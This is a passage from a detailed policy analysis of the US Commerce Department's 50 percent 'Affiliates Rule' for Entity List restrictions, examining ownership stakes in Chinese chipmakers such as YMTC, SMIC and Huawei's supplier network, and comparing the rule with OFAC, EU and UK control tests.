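With those stakes, the new company would be a covered affiliate by 0.19 percentage points if the rule were in force. TrendForce's *China's YMTC Launches $3B Wuhan Phase III Venture, Signaling NAND Expansion Ambitions* (2025) puts the company's registered capital at 20.72 billion yuan, nearly $3 billion. Either of two transactions, both tiny compared with the cost of the factory, could therefore bring YMTC's stake just under half. YMTC could sell shares that represent about 40 million yuan of that capital (roughly $5.5 million), or the Hubei investor could put in about 80 million yuan of new capital at the same price per share.

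For now, the new company is restricted only if BIS lists it by name, which matters because the factory is large. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* reports that it will process 100,000 wafers a month at full capacity, half as many as YMTC's two existing fabs combined. More than half of the factory's equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, but foreign toolmakers could still sell it a good deal.

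YMTC could also lose its majority stake in the third-phase company to its own parent. Baptista of Reuters reported in August 2026 that YMTC's parent, CCSH Corporation, had applied to sell shares in Shanghai. The rule extends from a listed company to the firms it owns, but not to its parent. If CCSH took over YMTC's 50.19 percent, the rule would no longer cover the third-phase company unless BIS had listed CCSH, even though the same group would own just as much of the factory. That transfer is hypothetical, but BIS does tell exporters to be careful with the parents of listed companies.

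If blocked persons sell enough shares in a company to bring their combined stake below 50 percent, OFAC no longer treats the company as automatically blocked, provided that the sale took place entirely outside US jurisdiction. OFAC tells businesses to check that the sale really happened and was not a sham, and warns that it may still sanction the company by name. The text of the Affiliates Rule does not address such sales, but presumably the rule applies based on who owns the firm at the time of export.

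So far, stakes in Chinese factories seem to have crossed the 50 percent threshold mainly for financial reasons. In 2018 SMIC sold 27 percent of its South China factory company to the Big Fund for $946.5 million and 22.9 percent to a Shanghai government fund for $800 million, according to Caixin's *Government Cash Fires Up Chinese Chipmaker's New Plant* (2018). SMIC and an affiliate kept 50.1 percent. By the end of 2025 SMIC's stake had fallen to 40.06 percent, too little for the company to be covered unless other listed parties owned at least another 9.94 percent. BIS has listed the company by name, so the change in ownership did not affect the restrictions.

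SMIC has been moving toward full ownership of Semiconductor Manufacturing North China, its 2013 joint venture in Beijing. Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025) reports that SMIC agreed to buy the remaining 49 percent for 40.6 billion yuan. Analysts at Minsheng Securities linked the sale to the Big Fund's first phase, which was old enough that the state wanted its capital back. Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) says that SMIC would pay the five sellers in new shares and that the plan had reached China's securities regulator by May 2026.

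Raising SMIC's stake in the venture from 51 percent to 100 percent has no effect under the ownership test. At the buyout's valuation, SMIC could have sold a little over 1 percent of the venture for about $120 million and taken its stake below half. It decided on the buyout three months after BIS published the rule, when the original one-year suspension had about ten months left. One deal proves little, but SMIC was evidently not trying to reduce its stake in this factory to below half.

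YMTC's group plans to give up its majority stake in Wuhan Xinxin, its foundry business. In June 2026 it announced that it would sell 39 percent of the company to an investment company owned by the local government, reducing its stake from 68.2 percent to 29.2 percent, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (2026). Caixin describes the sale as a way to simplify the group before it offers shares to the public. Wuhan Xinxin would remain restricted after the sale because it has its own entry on the Entity List.

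## Which restrictions a covered affiliate inherits

Wuhan Xinxin's entry on the Entity List shows which items need a license and how BIS will treat an application. A covered affiliate has no entry of its own, but under the Affiliates Rule it takes over the terms of its listed owners. If those terms differ, the strictest apply. While the rule is suspended, a joint venture inherits no restrictions from its listed shareholders.

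### The strictest owner sets the terms

BIS calls this the "rule of most restrictiveness". It applies to the items that need a license, the license exceptions exporters may use, and the policy for reviewing applications.

In the Federal Register's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Exporters need a license to send A anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will deny their applications. For B, they need a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case. C inherits A's stricter restrictions, so a supplier that could send B ordinary screws without a license would need one to send them to C, and probably would not get it. The same restrictions would apply to C if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35.

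A firm can inherit the stricter restrictions of a listed owner that holds only a small stake. *BIS Expands Impact of U.S. Export Controls with 50 Percent Rule* (Friedman, Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm with two listed owners, one holding 49 percent and the other 1 percent. Only the 49 percent owner can receive EAR99 items (those not on the Commerce Control List) without a license, but the firm is subject to the 1 percent owner's restrictions. If the firm owned half of another company, that company would inherit them too, although the 1 percent owner would have a claim on only half a percent of its profits.

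The same rule applies across lists. Latham & Watkins' *US Commerce Department Adopts “Affiliates Rule” Expanding Export Restrictions* (2025) gives the example of a firm owned 40 percent by a company on the Military End-User List and 10 percent by one on the Entity List. That firm would be subject to the stricter Entity List terms.

A small stake can also tighten the restrictions on a firm that the rule already covers. If one listed company owns 60 percent of a factory and another under harsher restrictions buys 1 percent, the harsher restrictions apply to the factory. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025) calls such outcomes odd and suggests that they may be good cases for an exclusion. They are hard to justify by the risk of diversion, since a 1 percent shareholder can rarely make a factory hand over a machine. But any minimum stake would be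 easy to exploit, because a group with several listed companies could hold its factories mostly through the one with the mildest restrictions and keep the share of the most restricted one just below the minimum.

License exceptions work the same way. BIS gives the example of JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station. Exporters can use an exception for certain government-related shipments to Integral, and could also use it for shipments to a firm that Integral half owned, unless Integral shared ownership with a listed company that had no such exception.

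A covered affiliate can probably face a combination of terms that none of its owners faces. Suppose one owner needs a license for every item but gets case-by-case review, and another needs one only for catalogue items but faces a presumption of denial. The wording suggests taking the strictest version of each term, so the affiliate would need a license for every item and face a presumption of denial. BIS's example does not settle the point because Company A is stricter than Company B in both respects. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) supports this reading with its view that when owners are under different partial restrictions, all of those restrictions apply to the affiliate.

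### How one owner brings a direct product rule

An inherited footnote can have a larger effect than an inherited license requirement, because it changes which foreign-made goods US export controls cover. The relevant footnotes are 1, which BIS uses mainly for Huawei companies; 3, for Russian and Belarusian military end users; 4, for companies involved in supercomputers and advanced AI chips; and 5, for companies involved in advanced chip production.

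Each footnote has its own foreign direct product rule, but Friedman and colleagues describe a common pattern. For a rule to apply, the foreign-made item must be the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or be made with equipment that is itself such a product. A footnoted company must also be involved, either as the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or because the item goes into something that the company makes or has ordered.

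BIS uses another hypothetical example to show how this passes to an affiliate. Company E, which has a footnote 3 designation, owns 35 percent of Company G, and Company F, which has a footnote 1 designation, owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent stake makes G a covered affiliate, so an exporter has to check foreign-made goods going to G against both footnotes. An item that meets only the footnote 1 conditions would need a license if it went to G, but would fall outside these rules if it went to E, G's largest listed owner.

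A footnoted owner can have the same effect when the other listed owner has no footnote. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) gives an example in which a listed owner without a footnote holds 45 percent and one with a footnote holds 5 percent. If the company they own is a chip factory, the 45 percent owner might be a foundry company, and the 5 percent owner might be an AI chip designer listed with footnote 4 that bought its stake to secure production capacity. An unlisted city fund would own the other half.

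Suppose this factory orders a machine that a foreign toolmaker builds abroad without US parts. If no direct product rule applied, the machine would not be subject to the EAR, and even the strictest listing would not require a license. But because of the factory's 5 percent owner, the toolmaker would have to check whether it built the machine with technology, software or equipment that the footnote 4 rule covers. If so, it would need a US license to deliver the machine. A foreign supplier of a component for that machine would have to do the same check, since the component would go into something the factory had ordered.

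If the designer sold its shares to the foundry company, the factory would still be a covered affiliate, but the footnote would no longer apply to it. If the designer sold them to the city fund instead, listed owners would hold only 45 percent of the factory, and it would inherit no restrictions.

BIS estimated that extending the direct product rules to affiliates would produce only five more license applications a year, compared with 170 from the main Entity List change. The number may be this small because few covered affiliates have a footnoted owner, but many suppliers would probably also drop the sale rather than apply. Squire Patton Boggs expected in *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* (2025) that suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands might pull back from these affiliates to avoid liability.

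The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the US chip industry, objected that such broad unilateral controls could curtail legitimate trade and weaken American companies against foreign competitors (SIA, 2025). The complaint about competition is strongest for affiliates that inherit no footnote, because a foreign supplier whose goods are outside the EAR can take the sale that an American company loses. An inherited footnote puts more of those foreign suppliers under the same requirement, but it also restricts more trade.

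### From one country to every foreign country

The Affiliates Rule also changes where a listing applies. Before the rule, only three Entity List entries applied worldwide, according to the Federal Register text. Under the rule, the restrictions apply to listed companies and their covered affiliates in every foreign country.

The regulation covers "any foreign entity" that meets the ownership test, including a separately incorporated subsidiary in Malaysia. The Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company is a harder case because it is part of the company itself. BIS said in its FAQs and in a table in the rule's introduction that such an office was now covered, but ArentFox Schiff could not find the change in the regulations.

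It is still uncertain whether the listing covers the office during the suspension. In an FAQ it reissued on November 10, 2025, BIS wrote that an entry's terms apply to the listed company "regardless of their location", which suggests that the listing does cover the office. But the question was about a listed company at an address other than the one in its entry, so BIS may not have been thinking of foreign offices.

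### Who stays outside

The rule does not cover US companies, even those wholly owned by a listed company. A sale of goods inside the United States is not normally an export, so the American subsidiary of a listed Chinese group can buy items, including AI chips, that its parent would need a license to receive. Sending them to the parent would be an export and would require that license. A seller who knew the subsidiary planned to send them without one would violate General Prohibition 10 by making the sale.

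Gibson Dunn attributes BIS's exclusion of US companies, which OFAC's rule covers, to the different purposes of the two rules. OFAC blocks property, which includes an owner's US companies as well as its foreign ones, while BIS is trying to prevent diversion. This is only part of the explanation, because a US subsidiary can divert goods too. The more basic reason is probably that a license requirement for ordinary domestic sales between US companies would no longer be an export control.

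The rule also does not change the status of a listed company's parents and sister companies. A sister company inherits restrictions only if listed parties own at least half of it.

A company that BIS has not named does not pass restrictions to the firms it owns at other addresses merely because it operates at a listed address. Many listed addresses belong to corporate service providers and may have many unrelated companies registered at them. BIS reasoned that a firm at another address might not present the same risk.

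BIS left the Unverified List and the Denied Persons List out of the ownership rule for different reasons. It puts a company on the Unverified List when circumstances outside the US government's control prevent it from completing a check on how the company uses US goods. A subsidiary may never have received such goods, so BIS may have had nothing to check. A denial order takes away a party's export privileges, usually after a violation. BIS can already extend an order to related persons through a procedure that gives them notice and a chance to respond, which an automatic ownership rule would not. BIS asked for comments on including both lists.

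Ownership by companies on some other government lists does not count either. Troutman Pepper Locke mentions the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. It also mentions military-intelligence end users, even those BIS has named.

A covered affiliate may also avoid the consequences that other laws attach to being on the Entity List. Under the Treasury's controls on American investment abroad, for example, some deals that would otherwise only require notice are prohibited if the company is "included on" the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule did not amend those controls. BIS's guidelines say that a covered affiliate is "considered to be listed", but those guidelines concern export licenses. It is safer to conclude that the affiliate inherits only export restrictions, unless another agency decides otherwise.

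### Asking for an exclusion

To obtain an exemption, a covered affiliate can ask the End-User Review Committee to change its owner's entry. The listed owner also keeps its existing right to request a change to its own entry, and the regulation does not expressly prevent it from using that right on an affiliate's behalf. Latham & Watkins and Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) both conclude that the request must come from the affiliate, which is slightly stricter than the regulation.

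It is less clear what a firm with several listed owners has to do. For Company C, a change to A's entry might be enough if A's 35 percent then no longer counted, since B's 15 percent alone would not make C a covered affiliate. If A's stake still counted and only A's terms stopped applying, C would need a change to B's entry too. BIS refers to modifying the relevant "entry or entries" without saying which of these it means.

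BIS expected about 35 exclusion requests a year across the Entity List and the Military End-User List. Gibson Dunn estimated that the rule covered thousands more companies, and potentially tens of thousands, so BIS evidently thought that hardly any would ask. Troutman Pepper Locke was fairly hopeful about those that did. It expected BIS to regularly miss unintended consequences, because the agency could not examine every company in a large group, and it thought a strong compliance program might help an affiliate's case. Squire Patton Boggs noted that the committee has historically been reluctant to remove anyone. A single department can block an exclusion, so the more pessimistic view seems right for most Chinese chip companies.

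Instead, exporters can always apply for a license for a particular sale, but BIS (2025) acknowledged in its press release on the rule that it generally presumes denial.

### The temporary license for joint ventures

Along with the rule, BIS issued a temporary general license that let exporters continue some sales to covered affiliates without applying for a license. It covered shipments to or within a group of allied and partner countries, such as a delivery to the Taiwanese or Singaporean subsidiary of a listed Chinese company. It also covered sales to joint ventures elsewhere, including in China but not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. One partner in the joint venture had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the allied and partner countries, and that partner could not be listed or be a covered affiliate itself.

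A factory in China that a listed company and a Japanese company owned equally would have qualified for the temporary license. YMTC's new factory company in Wuhan would not, because YMTC's partner is an investor backed by Hubei province. Ventures whose only outside shareholders are Chinese state funds, a common arrangement for Chinese fabs, would not have qualified either. Even a joint venture that qualified still needed any license required because of the item or its destination, so the temporary license alone did not allow shipments of advanced AI chips.

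BIS gave two expiry dates in the same notice, November 28, 2025 in the introduction and December 1 in the regulation itself. The earlier date comes from the Federal Register draft for public inspection, where BIS had left a placeholder for 60 days after filing, and 60 days after September 29 is November 28. The later date may have been counted from publication on September 30, since 60 days after that was a Saturday and December 1 was the following Monday.

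In *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), Davis Polk expected the later date to prevail, while other law firms were divided. BIS suspended the whole rule before either date, so the question never had to be settled. Both dates have now passed, so if the rule returns when the extended suspension ends and BIS does not issue a new temporary license, joint ventures with American or allied partners will presumably have no grace period.

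### An American holding company in the chain

If a listed Chinese company owns a Malaysian factory through a wholly owned holding company in Delaware, the rule probably covers the factory because it includes the word "indirectly". The holding company is outside the rule because the rule excludes US companies.

There is a serious argument against that reading. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that an exporter must determine whether each intervening company is covered before moving to the next. Davis Polk explains that under OFAC's version, a company in the middle counts either in full or not at all. In its example, a named party owns 49 percent of one company and 40 percent of a second, and the first company owns the other 60 percent of the second. The named party's economic interest in the second company is about 69 percent, yet OFAC does not block it. The named party's stake in the first company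 is below the threshold, so OFAC disregards the first company's stake in the second. If BIS disregards the Delaware company in the same way, the factory has no listed owner.

The company in Davis Polk's example drops out because the named party owns too little of it. The Delaware company is wholly owned by the Chinese company and drops out only because it is incorporated in the United States. This problem does not arise under OFAC's rules, which would block the Delaware company too. BIS copied OFAC's method but not its coverage of US companies, which may be an oversight.

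Elsewhere in the rule, BIS seems to use "indirect ownership" in its ordinary, broad sense. When it explained which terms Company D inherits, it assumed that no other listed party owned any of D, directly or indirectly, and it did not limit indirect ownership to ownership through covered firms. If that limit applied, a listed company could free any foreign subsidiary from the rule by registering a holding company in Delaware, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

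BIS does not appear to have said whether the Malaysian factory is covered when the company between it and the listed company is American. Its closest FAQ is about two successive 50 percent holdings and does not address that case. An exporter would be wise to treat the factory as covered, or to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

### How the reach differs from OFAC's

BIS's restrictions apply to goods subject to the EAR wherever they are, while OFAC's mainly bind US persons. Suppose a German distributor sells an American-made server to a company in Vietnam for euros, with no US person involved in the sale. If a listed company owned half of the customer, BIS's rule would require a license, because the server is still subject to the EAR in Germany. If a blocked person owned half of the customer instead, OFAC's prohibition would not usually bind the German distributor, though OFAC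 could still sanction it for giving the blocked person material support. Partly to cover sales like this, BIS has its own license requirement for parties blocked under certain OFAC programs, and the Affiliates Rule extended that requirement to the firms those parties own.

BIS's rule would not stop an American bank from lending to a covered affiliate, or an American law firm from advising one, as long as neither knowingly helped with an unlicensed export. If OFAC had blocked the same company, the bank would have to freeze any of the company's property that it held, and neither the bank nor the law firm could deal with the company without authorization.

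Both sets of rules can also apply to the same customer. Gibson Dunn describes a company owned 50 percent by a blocked person and 10 percent by an Entity List company. Even if an OFAC general license permitted Americans to do business with it, the company would still inherit the Entity List owner's terms under the rule of most restrictiveness, and an exporter would need a separate BIS license for anything those terms covered.

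The reverse mismatch arises because OFAC adds together only the stakes of owners under the same kind of sanction, as Foley Hoag explains. If a company on the Entity List owns 20 percent of a firm, a company on the Military End-User List owns another 20 percent, and a blocked person owns 10 percent, OFAC does not block the firm. BIS's rule would count all three stakes, as long as the blocked person was under one of the relevant OFAC programs, and the firm would inherit export restrictions from all three owners.

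## Influence below 50 percent: minority stakes, state funds and shared managers

The Affiliates Rule does not restrict a firm if listed companies together own less than half of it, however close their other ties are. A listed company can choose a firm's managers, send it engineers or buy most of its output without owning any of its shares. While the rule is suspended, share ownership does not extend restrictions to a firm either.

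BIS wrote the ownership rule to prevent diversion, but many of the firms around Huawei are a concern because they may help it do without foreign suppliers. A chemical supplier that sells its own product to the factories making Huawei's chips, for example, diverts nothing. The End-User Review Committee can list a firm for either reason, whereas the ownership rule makes sense mainly as a guard against diversion.

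### Hubble's small stakes

Huawei invests in its suppliers mostly through Hubble, a wholly owned subsidiary that it founded in April 2019, a month before BIS listed Huawei. CnTechPost (2020) describes Hubble as a response to US restrictions. RUSI's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* suggests that Huawei was anticipating them, which fits the dates better.

By September 2020, Hubble had bought into 17 Chinese technology companies. It has now backed more than 60 in semiconductors alone. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Invests in 60+ Chinese Chip Firms* (2025), summarizing Nikkei's reporting, says Hubble still held shares in more than 50 firms, with most stakes below 10 percent. MERICS's *Profile* of Huawei puts the number at 97 companies, apparently because it counts Hubble's investments in every industry.

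Some of Huawei's stakes are tiny. According to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*, it owns 4 percent of Vertilite, which makes semiconductors for the optical links in AI servers and opened a 550 million yuan plant in September 2025. It owns 2 percent of HHCK, which makes the heat-resistant resin that encases finished chips. HHCK's materials are also used in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. HHCK has agreed to buy its largest Chinese competitor for 1.6 billion yuan ($224 million). Huawei also has small stakes in Shanghai Winscene, which makes photoresist (the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits), and in Aerotech, which supplies valves and gas pipes to chip factories.

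If the rule were in force, Hubble would be a covered affiliate, so its stakes would count in full. Vertilite would still be 46 percentage points below the threshold, and HHCK would be 48 points below it. Hubble's shares would matter only in a firm where other listed companies already owned half or nearly half. There, even a 2 percent stake could subject the firm to Huawei's license terms and the direct product rule attached to them.

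A 4 percent shareholder can rarely outvote the other shareholders, so Huawei's influence over these firms probably comes more from doing business with them. Guo Ping, then a Huawei chairman, said in 2020 that the company used "investment and technology" to help its suppliers mature. A small supplier has good reason to do what Huawei asks if Huawei is a major customer and also helps to develop and test its product. DIGITIMES quotes the view that Huawei wants a supply chain "it can fully control", but stakes this small could not give it that control. None of these accounts reports that a Hubble company has passed American goods to Huawei.

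Some of Huawei's partners, such as Empyrean, a leading Chinese maker of chip-design software, have received no investment from Huawei. A source told Nikkei Asia that the two companies cooperate closely on development and testing. In December 2024, BIS listed Empyrean's Korean unit and seven companies that carry its Chinese name, Huada Jiutian. Its stated reason was that they help develop or produce chips for military use, so the listings did not require proof of a connection with Huawei.

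Huawei's network may become much larger. RUSI's commentary cites a report that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, announced a plan in February 2025 to work with 2,000 Chinese firms and make the supply chain 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028. Huawei is unlikely to buy meaningful stakes in that many companies, so it would have to work with most of them through contracts and joint engineering.

### State funds in the ownership count

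The Big Fund, China's national chip investment fund, usually invests much more in a factory than Hubble does in a supplier. But its stakes count toward the 50 percent threshold only if the fund is listed or is a covered affiliate.

China's largest semiconductor investment fund does not appear to be listed itself or to be at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. It is not among the 140 companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in December 2024, or among the 32 in the bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). According to Sayari's *Inside China's Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund*, its largest shareholder is an arm of the China Development Bank and its second largest is the state tobacco company. China Electronics Technology Group and China Mobile, which the US government has named as Chinese military companies, together own about 10 percent.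 The military-company lists do not count under the Affiliates Rule, and 10 percent would be far below the 50 percent threshold even if they did.

City and provincial funds seem not to be on the list either. The only obvious investment firms among the 140 additions were JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital. If so, a factory owned 49 percent by a listed company and the rest by state funds has a total listed ownership of 49 percent. When a state fund buys newly issued shares in a factory, the listed partner's percentage falls, and it can drop below half even if the partner sells nothing.

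The Chinese government may back both the state fund and the listed company in a joint venture, but the rule does not treat them as one owner for that reason. This is true even if both follow the same industrial policy and the fund lets the listed company run the factory.

BIS could change this by listing the Big Fund, but it would also have to list the fund's second and third phases, which are separate companies. Sayari counts 74 direct holdings and another 2,719 companies in the two tiers below, but it found no company in which the fund has a majority. Listing the fund would therefore directly restrict a firm only if other listed owners brought the total to 50 percent.

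Those firms would include some of the factories that matter most to US policy. SMIC's South China factory company, for example, is about 10 percentage points short of the threshold, so much less than half of the stake that the Big Fund bought in 2018 would be enough. (BIS has already listed this company by name, but the same arithmetic would apply to newer ventures.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security has listed investors before. It listed JAC Capital and Wise Road for helping the Chinese government try to acquire foreign chip manufacturers and move their capability to China. Because JAC is listed, any stake it holds in the companies above UNIC Capital counts toward UNIC's total. The Big Fund mainly finances factories in China, so the committee would need a different reason to list it, but the fund's investments in SMIC would probably qualify. Diplomacy may be the greater obstacle, since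 the Chinese state ultimately owns the fund's largest shareholder. Some companies also have both Chinese state and American investors. The Big Fund and Intel, for example, have both invested in VeriSilicon, a chip-design firm with offices in California and Texas.

### Factories and toolmakers tied to Huawei

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was assembling a hidden network of chip factories. TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims* reports the association's claim that Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three others, with about $30 billion in state funding. If those plants operated under other companies' names, Huawei might be able to use them to obtain American chipmaking equipment.

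The following year, Bloomberg's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* named SwaySure, Pensun and Si'En as chipmakers that officials were considering for listing. In December 2024, more than a year after the association's warning, BIS listed all three, along with seven other firms, because of the risk that they would help Huawei make chips.

SwaySure makes memory chips in Shenzhen. Exporters need a license to send it anything subject to the EAR. BIS reviews applications for certain advanced manufacturing equipment with a presumption of denial and considers other items case by case. SwaySure's Entity List entry also has footnote 5, which extends US controls to some foreign-made equipment.

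Later reports tie SwaySure more closely to Huawei. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a plan by Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government to build a memory factory in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) calls the project a joint venture and SwaySure a state-controlled company. It also repeats an allegation, which Huawei denies, that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 factories through state-owned fronts.

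If Huawei and SwaySure put the new factory in a separate company, neither firm's listing would cover it today. The Affiliates Rule would add the two firms' stakes together but would not count the state's shares, so it would cover the factory unless government investors or other unlisted owners held more than half.

Pensun is on the Entity List as Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, presumably its Chinese name, under the same terms as SwaySure. The public evidence linking it to Huawei is mainly BIS's finding and the earlier reports that Huawei had bought or was building most of the plants under consideration.

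PXW, another Shenzhen chipmaker, was already on the list when BIS added footnote 5 to its entry in December 2024, without mentioning Huawei. Press reports in 2022 said a former Huawei executive ran PXW. Shareholdings would not reveal this link, but a manager's previous job is weak evidence of who directs the company now.

SiCarrier makes chipmaking tools. BIS listed it in December 2024 for the same Huawei-related risk. The listing requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, but does not include a footnote 5 designation. Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* calls SiCarrier "Huawei-backed" but gives no shareholding. TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China's Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that SiCarrier and Huawei work together.

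SiCarrier also has a subsidiary, Qiyunfang, that released two chip-design programs in October 2025. Qiyunfang is not among the companies BIS added in December 2024 or September 2025. The Affiliates Rule was in force at the time of the release and would have covered Qiyunfang if SiCarrier owned at least half of it. Since the rule was suspended, Qiyunfang has apparently been unrestricted. When BIS lists a company for its ties to Huawei, that company's own subsidiaries can therefore remain unrestricted.

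Huawei also seems to work with a manufacturer in which it has no reported stake. Three people told Reuters in March 2026 that it was collaborating on a 7-nanometer process with Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest chipmaker. A separate source said that SiCarrier had helped to supply equipment, and another said that Biren, an AI-chip designer, was using the line for a prototype. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. It is not among the December 2024 or September 2025 additions either. Two listed companies, Huawei and Biren, may thus get advanced chips from a factory that neither owns, and a third, SiCarrier, is linked to it as a supplier.

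In September 2025 BIS listed GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC companies in Beijing without the required license. Seventeen days later, BIS cited this kind of diversion to justify the Affiliates Rule. But BIS did not say that SMIC owned any part of either firm, and if GMC and Jicun had no listed shareholders, the rule would not have covered them at any ownership threshold. Their purchases were already illegal, so the difficulty was detecting them in time.

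### What is a "significant" minority stake?

In the introduction to the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that "significant minority ownership" by a listed party is a red flag, as are other significant ties, such as "overlapping board membership or other indicia of control".

A red flag restricts exporters much less than coverage by the rule does. An exporter who ships without a license to a covered affiliate can be liable even after an honest mistake about who owns it. A red flag instead requires the exporter to ask further questions, such as where a machine will be installed and who will operate it. If the answers remove the concern, the sale can go ahead without a license, as long as the item and destination do not require one.

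The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that BIS had not defined "significant minority ownership". OFAC's 50 percent rule does not use the phrase, so exporters have no past cases to go by. SMIC's 40 percent stake in a factory is surely significant and Huawei's 2 percent stake in a resin maker probably is not, but a 15 percent stake with one board seat might or might not count as significant.

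The association asked BIS to define the phrase with criteria from US reviews of foreign investment. These include whether the most restricted listed party is the dominant minority owner, has board seats or proxy votes, holds special shares, or has agreed to act with other minority shareholders. The association also asked whether ties without ownership, such as strategic partnerships, count. BIS's wording about "other significant ties" seems broad enough to include some of them, perhaps even Huawei's work with Huali.

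A vague warning may lead a cautious supplier to turn down a customer that the rule does not restrict, even if the warning only obliges exporters to ask questions. If goods later reach Huawei, prosecutors could cite an ignored red flag as evidence that the supplier knew they would. The association's request for criteria is reasonable, though listed companies could also use a published percentage to work out how much they could own without attracting attention.

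BIS has yet to respond to the public comments on the original rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS extended the suspension without considering them and left them for later rulemaking. The suspension applies to the rule's amendments to the regulations. The warning about minority stakes was in the rule's introduction and never became a regulation, so the suspension does not formally affect it. Exporters still have a general duty to resolve red flags, and one who knows that Huawei has a seat on a customer's board would be unwise to ignore that connection.

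### Control tests and lower thresholds elsewhere

European and British sanctions consider control as well as ownership. EU guidance on asset freezes treats a firm as owned if a sanctioned person holds 50 percent or more of it (until 2024 the threshold was more than 50 percent). It also lists signs of control that apply whatever the size of the stake, including the power to appoint or remove most of the board, a majority of votes through an agreement with other shareholders, and dominant influence in practice.

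The UK test sets ownership at more than 50 percent of the shares or voting rights, so a 50-50 joint venture does not meet it, although BIS's rule would cover one. But a British sanction also applies to a firm if the sanctioned person can appoint or remove a majority of its board, or could reasonably be expected to get the firm run as they wish, "by whatever means", in most cases or in significant respects. British guidance is milder than BIS's rule on combined stakes, because it generally adds together the stakes of separate owners only if they have a joint arrangement.

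English judges have differed on how broadly to read the words "by whatever means". In 2023, in *Mints v National Bank Trust*, the Court of Appeal remarked that on this wording President Putin could be taken to control everything in Russia. The remark did not decide the case, and a High Court judge soon read the test more narrowly, as requiring influence that already exists. If US export controls had a similar test and BIS listed a senior Chinese official or central government body, a broad reading could cover every state-owned company in China.

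The Commerce Department's 2023 rules for CHIPS Act subsidies use a lower ownership threshold. They limit the joint research and technology licensing that subsidized companies can do with a "foreign entity of concern". A company can be one if the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea holds at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly. Companies organized in those countries are included anyway, so the threshold matters mainly for firms registered elsewhere. A Big Fund stake would count toward the 25 percent because the test includes the state's own shares, but it does not count under the Affiliates Rule.

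### Would a stricter test work better?

BIS has left open the possibility of a stricter test. It asked for comments on a lower threshold and wrote in one heading of the Affiliates Rule that national security requires the rule "or a stricter rule". It also noted that the committee can still list a firm below the threshold by name.

The argument for a lower threshold is that a company can often control a firm with less than half of its shares. If the other shareholders are passive, 40 percent may be enough, and state funds commonly let their partner run the factory. A 25 percent threshold would also be harder to avoid. YMTC could reduce its stake in its new Wuhan factory company to below 50 percent by selling 0.2 percent of the factory company's shares, but to get below 25 percent it would have to give up more than half of its stake.

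The table applies a 25 percent test and a British-style control test to eight firms. All eight are outside the 50 percent rule on the stakes shown, assuming they have no other listed owners. The control column is a rough judgment based on public reports.

| Firm | Listed company's reported stake | 25% test | Control test | On the Entity List by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHCK | Huawei, 2% | Outside | Probably outside | Apparently not |
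| Vertilite | Huawei, 4% | Outside | Probably outside | Apparently not |
| SMIC's South China factory company | SMIC, 40.06% | Covered | Probably covered | Yes |
| UNIC Capital | SMIC, 49.5% | Covered | Unclear | Apparently not |
| SwaySure | None | Outside | Depends on disputed reports | Yes |
| SiCarrier | None | Outside | Depends on disputed reports | Yes |
| Huali | None | Outside | Probably outside | Apparently not |
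| GMC Semiconductor | None | Outside | Unclear | Yes |

Of these eight, a 25 percent threshold would newly restrict only UNIC Capital, an investment firm that probably buys few American machines. The eight are not a representative sample, and a lower threshold would certainly cover many joint ventures that do not appear here. But a threshold of 25 or even 10 percent would miss nearly all of Hubble's investments.

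A lower threshold also has odd effects further down a chain, because a covered firm's whole stake counts at the next tier. With a 25 percent threshold, a listed company could own a quarter of a firm that owns a quarter of a second firm, which in turn owns a quarter of a third. The rule would restrict all three, although the listed company's economic interest in the last would be

25% × 25% × 25% ≈ 1.6%

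compared with 12.5 percent in a chain of 50 percent stakes. It would also have little say over the last firm if larger shareholders opposed it at each tier. BIS could avoid much of this by applying the lower threshold only to stakes that listed companies hold directly, but listed groups could then hold their shares through an extra company.

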